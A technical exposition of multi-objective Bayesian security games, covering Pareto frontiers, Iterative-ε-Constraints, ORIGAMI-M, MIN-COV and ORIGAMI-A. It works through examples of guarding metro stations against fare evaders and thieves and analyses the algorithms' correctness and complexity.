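DOBSS weights the attacker types by how likely they are, which makes the game a *Bayesian* security game. If Dᵢ(c) is the defender's payoff from an attack by type i under the coverage vector c, and pᵢ is the probability of that type, the defender maximizes

```
p₁ · D₁(c) + p₂ · D₂(c) + … + pₙ · Dₙ(c)
```

Brown and colleagues give three reasons for computing a frontier instead of one answer. The defender may not know the probability of each attacker type, comparing payoffs across types may be impossible or undesirable, and a single answer hides the trade-offs from the people who have to choose a plan. The sheriff's department told the researchers that it would prefer a set of alternatives to a single recommendation.

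The problem of comparing payoffs seems to me the most serious of these, because even with exact probabilities the department could not say how many dollars in fares an assault is worth. Not knowing the probabilities is a weaker reason, because anyone choosing between plans still has to consider them. Dᵢ(c) is the result of one attack by type i, and fare evaders strike every day while terrorists may never come.

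### Dominance and the frontier

A *multi-objective security game*, introduced by Brown, An and colleagues in *Multi-Objective Optimization for Security Games*, keeps the payoffs for each attacker type separate. The targets and guards are as before, but there are *n* attacker types, which act independently. All types face the same coverage vector, but each has its own four payoffs at every target. If type i attacks target t, the defender's expected payoff D(i,t) and the attacker's expected payoff A(i,t) follow the same formulas as with one attacker. Both 2012 papers misprint the formula for A(i,t), with the defender's uncovered payoff in place of the attacker's, but their algorithms use the correct formula.

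Each type chooses its target as the single attacker did, so a coverage vector gives the defender a list of *n* payoffs, D₁(c), …, Dₙ(c). One coverage vector *dominates* another if it does at least as well against every type and strictly better against at least one:

```
c dominates c′  if   Dᵢ(c) ≥ Dᵢ(c′) for every i,
                and  Dᵢ(c) > Dᵢ(c′) for at least one i
```

A coverage vector is *Pareto optimal* if no other dominates it. The *Pareto frontier* is the set of payoff lists that these vectors produce. If the defender moves from one point on the frontier to another, it always does worse against at least one attacker type.

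Each attacker type has its own attack set and its own level *k*, so there is no longer a single *k* to minimize. Coverage that lowers one type's *k* may be useless against another type.

### What a weighted sum can miss

If every weight is positive, maximizing a weighted sum always gives a point on the frontier, so one could try to find the whole frontier by solving the Bayesian game repeatedly with different weights. According to *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026), suitable weights exist for every point on the frontier if the achievable payoffs, together with everything worse than them, form a convex set. With two types, the frontier then never dips below a straight line between two of its points. Security games can easily violate this condition.

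Suppose a defender has one guard for two stations, Central and Park. Fare evaders prefer Central and thieves prefer Park:

| Attacker and station | Attacker, uncovered | Attacker, covered | Defender, uncovered | Defender, covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fare evader at Central | 3 | 0 | −20 | 0 |
| Fare evader at Park | 1 | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| Thief at Central | 1 | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| Thief at Park | 3 | 0 | −20 | 0 |

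The defender's payoffs are in different units for the two types, say lost fares and stolen property. Dividing the guard's time between the stations gives these results:

| Coverage of Central, Park | Fare evaders go to | Loss from fare evasion | Thieves go to | Loss from theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75, 0.25 | Park | 3 | Park | 15 |
| 0.55, 0.45 | Central | 9 | Park | 11 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | Central | 10 | Park | 10 |
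| 0.35, 0.65 | Central | 13 | Park | 7 |
| 0.25, 0.75 | Central | 15 | Central | 3 |

The top row is ORIGAMI's plan against fare evaders alone, and the bottom row is its plan against thieves alone. Under each plan, that attacker type is indifferent between the stations and goes where it does less damage. All five plans are on the frontier, as is any plan between the top and bottom rows.

No weights lead to a compromise, however. With equal weights, the losses add up to 18 in the top and bottom rows and to 20 in every plan between them. The weighted sum selects the top row if fare evasion gets slightly more weight than theft, and it selects the bottom row if fare evasion gets slightly less. A small change in the estimated probabilities therefore moves half of the guard's time from one station to the other. The lecture notes *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) warn of this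 tendency towards extreme solutions when the shape of the frontier isn't known in advance. *ParetoChat* (2026) uses the standard term *unsupported* for points that no weights can reach.

Drawing one of the two extreme plans at random each day doesn't help if attackers know only the odds, because they respond to the average coverage of 0.5 at each station. The defender then loses 10 to each type. Openly alternating the plans each week would reduce the loss to 9 for each type, but only if attackers could not choose their week.

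Brown and colleagues also compared the frontier with the Bayesian answer for equal weights, in random games with payoffs between −10 and 10. The largest gain against any one type from choosing another point on the frontier averaged 1.81. This is weak evidence against the Bayesian answer, because it ignores the losses against other types, which are unavoidable since the Bayesian answer is itself on the frontier. The figure mainly shows that the defender has a real choice between points on the frontier.

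### Tracing the frontier

To find points that weights may miss, the two 2012 papers build on the *ε-constraint method*, which maximizes the payoff against one type and sets minimum payoffs for the others. Each such problem is a *constrained subproblem*:

```
maximize D₁(c), subject to  D₂(c) ≥ b₂,  D₃(c) ≥ b₃,  …,  Dₙ(c) ≥ bₙ
```

The original method tries every combination of minimums on a grid fixed in advance. Brown and colleagues' algorithm, Iterative-ε-Constraints, instead uses each solution to choose the next minimums. They illustrate it with two attacker types and a step of ε = 5:

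| Minimum for type 2 | Point found | Payoff against type 1 | Payoff against type 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | A | 100 | 10 |
| 15 | C | 80 | 25 |
| 30 | E | 60 | 60 |
| 65 | F | 30 | 70 |
| 75 | G | 10 | 75 |
| 80 | infeasible | | |

The first subproblem has no minimum, so it gives the best possible result against type 1. A dominates any plan that does worse than 10 against type 2, so the algorithm raises the minimum to 10 + 5 = 15 and solves again. It continues until no plan meets the minimum.

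The frontier in this example is continuous from F onwards, with payoffs against type 2 ranging from 70 to 78. The algorithm finds only F and G on this stretch, so it misses the best possible result against type 2. A smaller ε would find more of these points but require more subproblems. In the two-station game, ε = 4 gives all five plans in the table except the even split.

One maximization per subproblem isn't enough, as the example with the minimum of 30 also shows. Two plans, D and E, both give 60 against type 1, but D gives only 40 against type 2 and E gives 60. A solver that maximizes only the first payoff could return either. The algorithm therefore fixes the first payoff at its maximum, maximizes the second, and so on through all the types. This is called *lexicographic maximization*, after the way a dictionary orders words by their first letter, then their second. *A multi-objective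 mixed integer linear programming model for supply chain planning* (2024) uses the same procedure for a problem with two objectives.

With more than two types, there are several minimums to raise, and the search branches. For each type after the first, the algorithm creates a new subproblem in which only that type's minimum goes up:

```
trace(b):                        start with no minimums
    if b has been tried before:  return
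    solve the subproblem with minimums b
    if it is infeasible:         record b as infeasible and return
    v ← the payoffs found
    for i = 2, …, n:
        b′ ← b, with bᵢ replaced by vᵢ + ε
        if b′ is not at least as strict as a recorded infeasible b:
            trace(b′)
```

The search ends because each step raises a minimum by at least ε and the payoffs have an upper limit.

### Pruning the search

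Different branches can reach the same minimums, so the algorithm keeps a list of the ones it has tried and doesn't repeat the search below them. It also keeps a list of infeasible minimums, which lets it skip stricter ones. For example, if no plan can guarantee 6 against type 2, no plan can guarantee 6 against type 2 and 2 against type 3.

The journal article adds a rule for identifying when different minimums lead to the same solution. Suppose the minimums b produced the payoffs v. Any stricter minimums that v still meets must produce v again, because the stricter subproblem has fewer plans to choose from and the previous best plan is still among them. In the example above, a minimum of 65 produced F, so any minimum between 65 and 70 would also produce F. In tests with a fast approximate solver, this rule cut the average running time from 34.5 to 23.1 seconds with four types, and from 813.8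 to 588.7 seconds with five. It made little difference with two or three types.

### What the search guarantees

With an exact solver, every point that the search finds is on the frontier. If another plan dominated one that the search had found, it would do at least as well against every type, so it would meet the same minimums. It would also have the higher payoff against the first type where the two plans' payoffs differ, so lexicographic maximization would have chosen it instead.

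The search can miss points, but every missed point is close to one that it finds. Let w be the payoffs at a missed point. We can follow the search from its first subproblem, always staying in branches whose minimums w meets:

1. The first subproblem has no minimums, so w meets them.
2. Suppose w meets the current minimums and the solver finds v. If w beats v by ε or more against some type after the first, go to the branch that raises that type's minimum to vᵢ + ε. Then w still meets all the minimums.
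3. The search is finite, so this has to stop at some v that w does not beat by ε or more against any type after the first.
4. Since w met the minimums and the solver maximized the payoff against type 1, v is at least as good as w against type 1.

So for every point the algorithm misses, it finds one that is at least as good against type 1 and less than ε worse against each of the other types. In the example, the missed point with 78 against type 2 is 3 better than G against that type and no better against type 1.

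Pruning doesn't affect this guarantee. The path never enters a branch that the infeasible list would rule out, because w meets the minimums. If another rule has removed a branch, an earlier subproblem with the same solution and equal or looser minimums takes its place. The path cannot loop, because each new solution comes strictly later than the last in the dictionary order.

Using one step size ε for all types is odd in a method designed for harms without a common unit, because a step of 1 might be trivial in thousands of dollars but enormous in lives. The proof also works with a separate step for each type, so the defender can choose each step in that type's own unit. Type 1 has no error from the step size, which is a reason to put the most serious threat first.

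### The exact program for one subproblem

Brown and colleagues solve each subproblem exactly with an extension of ERASER, the 2009 mixed-integer program. ERASER's attack variables and payoff constraints now appear once for each attacker type, while all types share the coverage probabilities. The variable a(i,t) is 1 if type i attacks target t, dᵢ and kᵢ are the defender's and the attacker's payoffs from type i's attack, and Z is again a very large constant. To maximize the payoff against type j, the program is

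```
maximize dⱼ, subject to

one attack per type:  a(i,t) is 0 or 1, and for each i they add up to 1
resource limit:       0 ≤ cₜ ≤ 1 for every t, and the cₜ add up to at most m
defender's payoffs:   dᵢ − D(i,t) ≤ (1 − a(i,t)) · Z       for every i and t
attackers' payoffs:   0 ≤ kᵢ − A(i,t) ≤ (1 − a(i,t)) · Z   for every i and t
already maximized:    dᵢ = its maximum                     for every i < j
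minimum payoffs:      dᵢ ≥ bᵢ                              for every i > j
```

The solver runs this program for j = 1, 2, …, *n*, so each subproblem takes up to *n* runs. After the first run, only d₁ is reliable. The program only requires d₂ to lie between its minimum and the defender's payoff at the target selected for type 2, and that target may not be the best for the defender among those tied. The later runs determine the remaining values.

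The program has *n* × *T* yes-or-no variables, but the number of cases grows much faster. ERASER has to consider *T* possible targets of attack. With three types and 70 stations, there are 70³ = 343,000 combinations of targets, each with its own linear program. For a fixed number of types, the number of combinations is polynomial in the number of targets, but each additional type multiplies it by *T*. The same papers therefore also develop faster solvers based on ORIGAMI.

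### How many subproblems does the frontier take?

Brown and colleagues state that if the frontier has K separate points, their method finds all of them by solving on the order of *n* × K subproblems, while they say a 2006 method by Laumanns, Thiele and Zitzler needs on the order of Kⁿ⁻¹. The claim holds for two attacker types, but the argument for it fails with three or more.

The search can miss frontier points if ε is too large, and the value the papers recommend can be too large. They recommend half the smallest distance between any two frontier points, where distance means the largest difference in any payoff. If the frontier consists of (100, 10) and (80, 11), the distance is 20, so ε is 10. After finding the first point, the search would require at least 20 against type 2 and miss the second. For two objectives, *Hypervolume-based column-and-constraint generation for bi-objective two-stage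 robust mixed-integer programs* (2026) avoids this by requiring the step to be no larger than the smallest gap in the constrained objective, which is 1 here. With more types, the same has to hold for every constrained payoff in which two points differ.

A more serious problem is that the count assumes the search finds each point only once. In that case, K subproblems succeed and each has *n* − 1 branches, which makes 1 + (*n* − 1)K subproblems. With two types this is K + 1, which matches the five points and six subproblems in the example above. With three types, the same point can turn up in two branches. Suppose the frontier consists of (10, 1, 1) and (9, 5, 5), and ε is 1. The search finds the first point, then requires at least 2 against type 2 in one branch and at least 2 against type 3 in the other. Both branches find (9, 5, 5). None of the pruning rules prevents this, because neither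 set of minimums is stricter than the other, so the search solves six subproblems instead of five. The journal article states in its discussion of pruning that "generating some duplicate solutions is unavoidable".

Duplicates also made the general problem hard for other researchers. Dächert and Klamroth (2013), in *A linear bound on the number of scalarizations*, knew of no earlier method with a linear bound for more than two objectives. They proved a bound of 2K − 1 subproblems with ε-constraints for three objectives, but they needed a special rule to divide the search without redundant parts. A linear count is therefore possible for the metro's three attacker types, though the 2012 argument doesn't establish it for Iterative-ε-Constraints.

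For more objectives, *On the representation of the search region in multi-objective optimization* (Klamroth, Lacour and Vanderpooten, 2015) examines how many separate zones remain to be searched once K points are known. With *n* objectives, this number grows in the worst case like K^⌊*n*/2⌋. This implies that the 2012 claim is false in general for five or more attacker types. With five types, the search sets minimums for four of them. To be sure that it has missed nothing, it must find a separate infeasible subproblem for every zone that the known points leave open in those four dimensions, and there can be on the order of K² such zones.

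Security games may never produce frontiers this difficult. When Klamroth and colleagues generated points at random, the number of zones grew roughly in proportion to K. But each new point added about 6.5 zones with four objectives, 32 with five and 166 with six, so the number added per point rose much faster than *n*.

A bound of *n* × K, even if correct, does not determine the size of K. Even in the two-station game the frontier is continuous, so K is infinite and the practical question is how many points the search returns for a given ε. With *n* types, the frontier can be a surface of *n* − 1 dimensions. If each payoff ranges over 20 units and ε is 1, covering such a surface could take on the order of 20² = 400 points with three types and 20⁴ = 160,000 with five.

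For a model of the metro with 70 stations, 14 guards and three attacker types, the search with ε = 1 returned 100 plans. To help someone choose among them, Brown and colleagues recommend a scatter plot with one attacker type on each axis and the third shown by colour. They don't give a source for the payoffs, so the plans illustrate the method and are not advice for the sheriff's department.

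## 2012 to 2014: ORIGAMI-M, ORIGAMI-A and their variants

The exact program for a constrained subproblem is slow because it has to simultaneously choose the coverage and work out which target each attacker type strikes. Brown and colleagues therefore began with a simpler problem, finding the least coverage that reaches given minimum payoffs against every attacker type at once. If this requires more than the *m* guards available, the subproblem has no solution.

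Their algorithm for this question is ORIGAMI-M, where the M stands for multiple objectives. A second algorithm, ORIGAMI-A, runs ORIGAMI-M repeatedly with different minimums to find the highest payoffs the defender can reach. Both appeared in the 2012 conference paper. The journal article, published online that November and in print in 2014, added two variants of ORIGAMI-M.

### A second attacker type

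Take the earlier game with one guard and four targets, call its attacker type A, and add a type B. Each cell gives the uncovered payoff first and the covered payoff second:

| Target | Type A | Defender against A | Type B | Defender against B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 / −10 | −10 / 5 | 2 / −8 | −2 / 3 |
| 2 | 8 / −2 | −6 / 4 | 4 / −6 | −3 / 3 |
| 3 | 5 / −5 | −9 / 2 | 9 / −1 | −8 / 6 |
| 4 | 2 / −8 | −3 / 3 | 7 / −3 | −4 / 5 |

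The best plan against A alone covers targets 1 to 4 with probabilities 0.34, 0.48, 0.18 and 0, and gives the defender −1.2. Under this plan, type B would get 7.2 at target 3 and 7 at target 4, so it strikes target 3 and the defender gets −5.48. The best plan against B alone covers targets 2, 3 and 4 with probabilities 0.07, 0.57 and 0.37. The defender gets −0.07 against B, but type A strikes target 1, which is uncovered, and the defender gets −10.

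Most compromises lie between (−1.2, −5.48) and (−10, −0.07), where the first number is the payoff against A. To test whether a compromise is possible, the defender sets a minimum payoff against each type and calculates the least coverage that meets both minimums.

### Repairing one minimum at a time

ORIGAMI-M starts with no coverage and looks for an attacker type against which the defender's payoff is below the required minimum. It adds the least coverage that meets this minimum, then checks all the types again. It never reduces coverage along the way. The loop ends when every minimum is met or no guards are left.

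Suppose the minimums are −6 against type A and −4 against type B. With no coverage, A strikes target 1 and the defender gets −10. Placing 0.1 of a guard there makes A indifferent between targets 1 and 2, so under the usual rule A strikes target 2 and the defender gets −6. B still strikes target 3, where the defender gets −8. Placing 0.2 of a guard there makes B indifferent between targets 3 and 4, so B strikes target 4 under the same rule and the defender gets −4. The plan meets both minimums with 0.3 of a guard.

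Here are the results for this pair of minimums and three others:

| Minimum against A, B | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 | Target 4 | Total coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6, −4 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.200 | 0 | 0.30 |
| −4.5, −2 | 0.175 | 0.150 | 0.422 | 0.222 | 0.97 |
| −4, −2 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.422 | 0.222 | 1.04 |
| −6, −0.7 | 0.111 | 0.021 | 0.521 | 0.321 | 0.975 |

The third pair needs more than one guard, so no plan achieves it. The first three pairs take one repair per type, because the coverage that type B's minimum requires does not change what type A does.

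The last pair takes three repairs. The first again puts 0.1 of a guard at target 1. The second has to lower B's payoff so far that target 2 also needs coverage of 0.021. That makes target 2 slightly less attractive to type A, so A goes back to target 1 and the defender's payoff against A falls to −8.5. The third raises the coverage of target 1 from 0.1 to 0.111 and restores the tie. The defender then gets −5.79 against A and −0.7 against B.

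### Expanding the attack set

To repair one minimum, ORIGAMI-M uses the loop from the 2009 algorithm with two differences. It starts from the coverage left by earlier repairs, so it sorts the targets by their value to the attacker type under that coverage. It also stops as soon as the minimum holds, instead of using all the guards.

When the minimums are −4.5 and −2, the repair for type B starts with the coverage left by the first repair, which is 0.175 at target 1 and 0.15 at target 2. Target 3 is worth 9 to B, target 4 is worth 7 and target 2 is worth 2.5. Lowering target 3 to 7 takes 0.2 of a guard and adds target 4 to the attack set, but the defender's best payoff among the tied targets is then −4, below the minimum of −2. Lowering both targets to 2.5, to match target 2, would take another 0.9, and only 0.475 is left. ORIGAMI-M splits the 0.475 equally between them, which lowers B's payoff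 to 4.625 and gives the defender −1.86, meeting the minimum but using the whole guard.

Sometimes the next target cannot join the attack set with any number of guards. Brown and colleagues call such a target noninducible. Target 3 is an example in the earlier variant of this game, where a failed attack on target 2 is still worth 6 to type A. In such cases, ORIGAMI-M lowers the type's payoff only to the highest covered payoff in the attack set and tests the minimum once more. In that variant, a minimum of 4.5 against type A cannot be met even with two guards.

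If every target is in the attack set and some coverage is left, ORIGAMI-M tries once more, using the subroutine that also removes excess coverage.

### Removing the excess with MIN-COV

Expanding the attack set one target at a time usually overshoots the minimum, because each jump goes all the way to the next target's payoff. A subroutine called MIN-COV looks for a cheaper plan between the last jump that failed and the one that succeeded. It considers each target in the attack set as the one the type might strike:

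1. Give the target just enough coverage to make an attack there worth the minimum to the defender. If bᵢ is the minimum against type i, this coverage is (bᵢ − Dᵘ) / (Dᶜ − Dᵘ), where Dᶜ and Dᵘ are the defender's covered and uncovered payoffs there. If the target already has more, leave it as it is.
2. Calculate what an attack there is then worth to the type.
3. Wherever another target is worth more, raise its coverage until the two are equal.
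4. Add up the coverage, and keep the cheapest plan found.

For type B and the minimum of −2, the calculation for all four targets looks like this:

| Target struck | Coverage it has | Type B's payoff | Total coverage of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.175 | 0.25 | 2.10 |
| 2 | 0.167 | 2.33 | 1.475 |
| 3 | 0.429 | 4.71 | 0.982 |
| 4 | 0.222 | 4.78 | 0.969 |

MIN-COV checks only targets 3 and 4 here, because the others are not in the attack set, and it selects target 4. The repaired plan uses 0.969 of a guard instead of the whole guard.

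The plan in the table that uses the least coverage also has the highest payoff for type B. This always holds, because a higher payoff level needs less coverage, so a program does not need to compare complete plans. For each target, it calculates what the type would get there once the defender could accept an attack. It then takes the highest result as the new level and applies the coverage formula once. If the new level is below some target's covered payoff to the type, the minimum cannot be met. This method takes a number of steps proportional to *T* and needs no sorting, whereas building a complete plan for each target takes up to *T*² steps.

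The printed pseudocode for MIN-COV also needs correcting. In both papers, the first step's formula uses the attacker's payoffs where the text calls for the defender's. A more harmful error is that MIN-COV accepts any plan that fits within the *m* guards, even one that needs more coverage than the plan it is supposed to improve. In the first repair for type A, with a minimum of −6, expansion finds the plan that uses 0.1 of a guard, but MIN-COV considers only target 1 and returns a plan that uses 0.63. With a minimum of −2 against B, ORIGAMI-M would then report failure, although 0.74 of a guard is enough. Requiring MIN-COV's plan to use less than the expansion's total fixes this.

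The journal version's pseudocode also abandons the whole search when one target would need more than full coverage, whereas the text rules out only that target. The conference version's pseudocode lacks a step that keeps the plan from the expansion when MIN-COV finds none that uses less coverage, so the loop would repeat the same repair forever.

### Why a least coverage exists

An algorithm can safely repair one minimum at a time because one plan has the least coverage at every target simultaneously. Without such a plan, there might be two ways to satisfy type A, one needing less coverage by itself and the other needing less in combination with type B's minimum, and an algorithm that handled A alone would choose the wrong one. Brown and colleagues rely on the existence of this plan without proving it.

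The proof rests on a simple property. Take two coverage vectors that both meet a type's minimum, and form a third by giving each target the smaller of its two coverages. The third vector also meets the minimum:

1. Call the two vectors c and c′, and let *k* and *k′* be the type's best payoffs under them. Name them so that *k* is at least as high as *k′*. Let *s* be the target that the type strikes under c.
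2. The type gets *k* at *s* under c, and at most *k′* there under c′. Since coverage hurts the attacker, *s* has no more coverage in c than in c′. The third vector therefore gives *s* the same coverage as c does.
3. At every other target, the third vector has the coverage of either c or c′, so the type gets at most *k* anywhere. It gets exactly *k* at *s*, which puts *s* in the attack set.
4. An attack on *s* gives the defender the same payoff as under c, and c met the minimum. If the type strikes a different tied target, the defender does at least as well there.

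The argument works for each type separately, so it also works for all the minimums together. For each of the *T* targets, some plan meets all the minimums with the lowest possible coverage of that target. Taking the smallest coverage of each target across these *T* plans gives a vector that meets every minimum, and no plan that meets them covers any target less. This vector therefore has the smallest total coverage, so the defender can meet the minimums only if that total is at most *m*.

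The tie-breaking rule gives step 4 and also ensures that a lowest possible coverage exists. If ties went against the defender, 0.1 of a guard at target 1 would not send type A to target 2, but any larger amount would, so there would be no least amount.

Brown and colleagues first used ORIGAMI-M to speed up their exact program. They replaced the lower bound of 0 on each target's coverage with the coverage that ORIGAMI-M had computed, which leaves the solver fewer plans to search. Knowing only the smallest *total* coverage would not justify this, but the proof also shows that a plan with a larger total can't have less coverage at any target.

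It also explains why the repairs never add too much coverage. Suppose the current coverage is nowhere above the least vector. The least vector meets the minimum under repair, and the repair adds only the least coverage needed to meet that minimum, so the result is still nowhere above the least vector. When no unmet minimum remains, the coverage must equal the least vector. The order of the repairs affects only how many there are.

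### A repair loop that never ends

The argument does not show that the loop stops, and it doesn't always. Consider a site with two gates, one guard and two attacker types. Each cell again gives the uncovered payoff first:

| Target | First type | Defender against first type | Second type | Defender against second type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North gate | 8 / 3 | −1 / 0 | 10 / 0 | −10 / −5 |
| South gate | 10 / 0 | −10 / −5 | 8 / 3 | −1 / 0 |

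The defender wants at least −1 against each type, so the first type has to strike the north gate and the second type the south gate. The first type does so if the south gate's coverage is at least 0.2 plus half the north gate's. The second type does so if the north gate's coverage is at least 0.2 plus half the south gate's. Coverage of 0.4 at each gate satisfies both conditions and leaves 0.2 of the guard unused.

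ORIGAMI-M never gets there:

| Repair | Type repaired | North gate | South gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | second | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 3 | first | 0.3 | 0.35 |
| 4 | second | 0.375 | 0.35 |
| 5 | first | 0.375 | 0.3875 |

Each repair makes one gate less attractive to the type that is supposed to strike it, and that type moves to the other gate. The shortfall from 0.4 halves every time but never reaches zero. After every repair, one of the types still strikes the wrong gate, and the defender's payoff against it is between −10 and −8, so the error in the defender's payoff is too large to ignore.

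In practice the loop would stop, because a computer rounds its numbers. A program that treated payoffs within a millionth of each other as tied would finish this example after 23 repairs. With other payoffs, the steps can shrink much more slowly.

The loop can run forever only on subproblems that have a solution. The coverage only rises, so if it stayed within the limits, it would converge to some vector. That vector would meet every minimum, by the same tie-breaking rule that makes borderline plans acceptable. So if no plan meets the minimums, the coverage must exceed the limits after finitely many repairs, though possibly very many.

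One remedy is to stop after a few repairs and fix the target each type is supposed to strike. All the conditions are then linear, so a single linear program finds the least coverage. For the two gates, it directly gives 0.4 each. If the chosen targets are wrong, the algorithm has to try others.

In random games with ten targets, Brown and colleagues found that a call to ORIGAMI-M made an average of 1.78 repairs with two attacker types and 5.3 with five. They conclude that one pass through the types is usually enough and that repairs seldom undo each other. The averages probably somewhat understate the number of repairs in a successful call, since they include calls that gave up early because the minimums were impossible. They are also a poor guide to the worst case. But an endless loop requires two types whose preferences interlock as they do at the gates, and random payoffs don't seem to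 produce this often.

### ORIGAMI-M-BS and DIRECT-MIN-COV

The two variants in the journal article change how a single repair works. ORIGAMI-M-BS uses binary search to find the smallest attack set that meets the minimum. It starts with about half the targets. If there are enough guards for the set but it is too small to meet the minimum, the search moves to larger sets. If the set meets the minimum, needs too many guards or includes a noninducible target, the search moves to smaller ones. This works because enlarging the attack set never hurts the defender against that type. MIN-COV then removes the excess as before.

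The search needs only about log₂ *T* guesses, but it can miss a solution that lies between two sizes. Suppose type A is the only attacker and the minimum is −2. Bringing target 1 down to target 2's payoff gives the defender −6, and bringing both down to target 3's gives −3. Both results are below the minimum, so these sets are too small. Adding target 4 would take 1.3 guards, which is too many. No sizes remain, so the printed algorithm reports that the minimum is impossible, although coverage of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1 at the first three targets meets it with 0.8 of a guard. ORIGAMI-M finds this plan because it distributes its remaining coverage before reporting failure, starting from targets that are already tied. ORIGAMI-M-BS also distributes the remaining coverage, but it starts from targets that are not tied, and here it leaves type A striking target 1. Running MIN-COV on all the targets whenever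 the search finds no solution would fix this problem.

DIRECT-MIN-COV omits the attack set. It runs MIN-COV with every target as a candidate, as in the table for type B above, and keeps the plan that uses the least coverage. The program is much shorter and does not sort anything, but it may build complete plans for targets that expanding the attack set would have ruled out. Which method is faster depends on how large the attack set has to be. ORIGAMI-M stops early when a few targets are enough. Finding the set first saves little time when it must include nearly every target.

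In the worst case, all three methods take on the order of *T*² steps for one repair. Binary search doesn't change this, since MIN-COV may still have to build a plan for nearly every target.

### ORIGAMI-A

ORIGAMI-M can test minimums but cannot maximize anything. ORIGAMI-A, where the A stands for approximate, gets from one to the other by binary search on the defender's payoffs. It adds a minimum for the first attacker type to the minimums already set for the others, and adjusts it:

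```
start with the minimums b₂, …, bₙ and set b₁ to the defender's
    lowest uncovered payoff against type 1

for i = 1, …, n:
    low  ← bᵢ
    high ← the defender's highest covered payoff against type i
    while high − low > α:
        bᵢ ← (low + high) / 2
        if ORIGAMI-M can meet all the minimums:
            keep its coverage, and set low ← bᵢ
        otherwise:
            high ← bᵢ
    bᵢ ← the defender's payoff against type i under the kept coverage
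```

The tolerance α determines when the search for one type stops. Like the exact program, ORIGAMI-A takes the types in order and preserves the results already achieved against earlier types. Either variant can replace ORIGAMI-M inside the loop.

Suppose the defender in the two-type game requires a payoff of at least −2 against type B and wants the best payoff against type A. The search range runs from −10 to 5. The first guess, −2.5, fails because it needs 1.27 guards. The next two, −6.25 and −4.375, succeed with 0.74 and 0.99 guards. The fourth, −3.44, needs 1.13 and fails. The guesses converge on −4.296, where the least coverage uses exactly one guard. With α = 0.001, this takes 14 guesses, because 15 / 2¹⁴ is the first width below α. The search for type B then gains almost nothing, since hardly any coverage is left.

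The printed version of ORIGAMI-A starts each test from zero coverage. It could save work by starting from the coverage of its last successful guess. Stricter minimums can't lower the least coverage required, so all of that coverage will still be necessary.

The resulting plan may be slightly worse than one on the frontier, but any plan that does at least as well against every type does at most α better against any one of them. If such a plan did more than α better against type 1, a test that failed would have succeeded. The same is true for each later type, because the plan also meets the minimums fixed before that type was tested.

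When ORIGAMI-A replaces the exact program in the search for the frontier, the search has two sources of error, α from ORIGAMI-A and ε from the step size. For every point on the frontier, it finds a plan that is at most α worse against type 1 and at most ε worse against each other type. Because the two errors affect different types, they don't add up, and Brown and colleagues bound the overall error by the larger of the two. Halving α takes only one more guess per type, whereas halving ε can multiply the number of subproblems, so α can be small enough to ignore. They used 0.001 for α and usually 1 for ε. The bound assumes that every call to ORIGAMI-M returns a correct answer.

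### Is one subproblem NP-hard?

Brown and colleagues describe ORIGAMI-A as polynomial in the size of the game, but they also describe a single maximization in the exact program as NP-hard, citing Conitzer and Sandholm's 2006 result for Bayesian games. Both statements can be true only if P = NP. If ORIGAMI-M always ran in polynomial time, binary search could find the exact maximum as well as an approximate one. The maximum is the solution of a linear program, so it is a fraction whose number of digits is limited by the length of the payoffs. A small enough α identifies that fraction, and the number of guesses grows only with the number of digits.

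The claim that ORIGAMI-A runs in polynomial time has a gap, because it accounts for the work in each repair but not the number of repairs, which can be infinite. The hardness claim has a different gap, because a Bayesian game maximizes a weighted sum of payoffs, whereas a constrained subproblem has a separate minimum for each type.

In 2012 there seems to have been no proof that even Bayesian *security* games of this kind are hard. In *Catcher-Evader Games* (2016), Li, Conitzer and Korzhyk gave the first proof they knew of, for games in which each attacker type strikes only one target. They encode the satisfiability problem, which asks whether *v* variables can be set to true or false so that every clause in a list is true. Each variable has two targets, one for the variable and one for its negation, and the defender has *v* guards. Guarding a target full-time means that the statement it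 represents is false.

In this construction, if the defender covers both a variable and its negation, or every target in a clause, some attacker type strikes a target where the defender's loss is infinite. Another 2*v* types each watch one of the variables' targets. Each of these types strikes a bonus target, worth 1 to the defender, only if the target it watches has a full-time guard. All attacker types are equally likely, and the defender reaches the required average only if *v* of these 2*v* types strike the bonus target.

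The proof needs the weighted sum because any *v* of the 2*v* counting types are enough. Setting separate minimums would require specifying the *v* types in advance, which would reveal which statements are false. So the proof does not carry over to a constrained subproblem.

The least-coverage proof also doesn't carry over to a weighted sum, because two plans can meet a limit on the sum while their target-by-target minimum exceeds it. In the earlier game with fare evaders and thieves at two stations, covering Central with probability 0.75 and Park with probability 0.25 gives a total loss of 18, and so does swapping the two probabilities. Taking the smaller coverage at each station gives 0.25 and 0.25, which raises the total loss to 30.

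Bodirsky and Mamino (2015) study this property in *Tropically convex constraint satisfaction*. They consider constraints built from linear inequalities for which taking the larger of two solutions in every coordinate gives another solution, and their results apply equally to taking the smaller. The minimums of a security game belong to this class. Bodirsky and Mamino prove that adding any constraint without the property to the full class makes it NP-hard, but they leave the complexity of the class itself open.

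They also identify an easier subclass, where the constraints leave no real choice between alternatives. A security game belongs to it when each attacker type has only one target where the defender could accept an attack, as in the example of the two gates. One linear program is then enough to solve the problem. Types with several acceptable targets make it harder, because the coverage that steers one type may depend on which targets the others attack.

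This difficulty is limited when the number of attacker types is fixed, because the number of combinations of attacked targets is then polynomial. A single subproblem can therefore be NP-hard only if the number of attacker types can grow.

When the number of types does grow, the problem is at least as hard as deciding who wins a *mean payoff game*. In such a game, two players take turns moving a token along the arrows of a network, each arrow carries a payment, and the winner depends on the average payment in the long run. To see the connection, suppose a guard lowers a type's payoff by the same amount at every target. If the defender can accept an attack on target 1 or 2 but not on target 3, the type's minimum becomes

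```
c₃  ≥  the smaller of  c₁ + a  and  c₂ + b
```

where a and b are constants that depend on the type's payoffs. Bodirsky and Mamino note that solving a system of such inequalities (in mirror image, with "larger" for "smaller") is equivalent to solving mean payoff games. *Tropical polyhedra are equivalent to mean payoff games* (2009) makes a similar connection for a broader family of inequalities.

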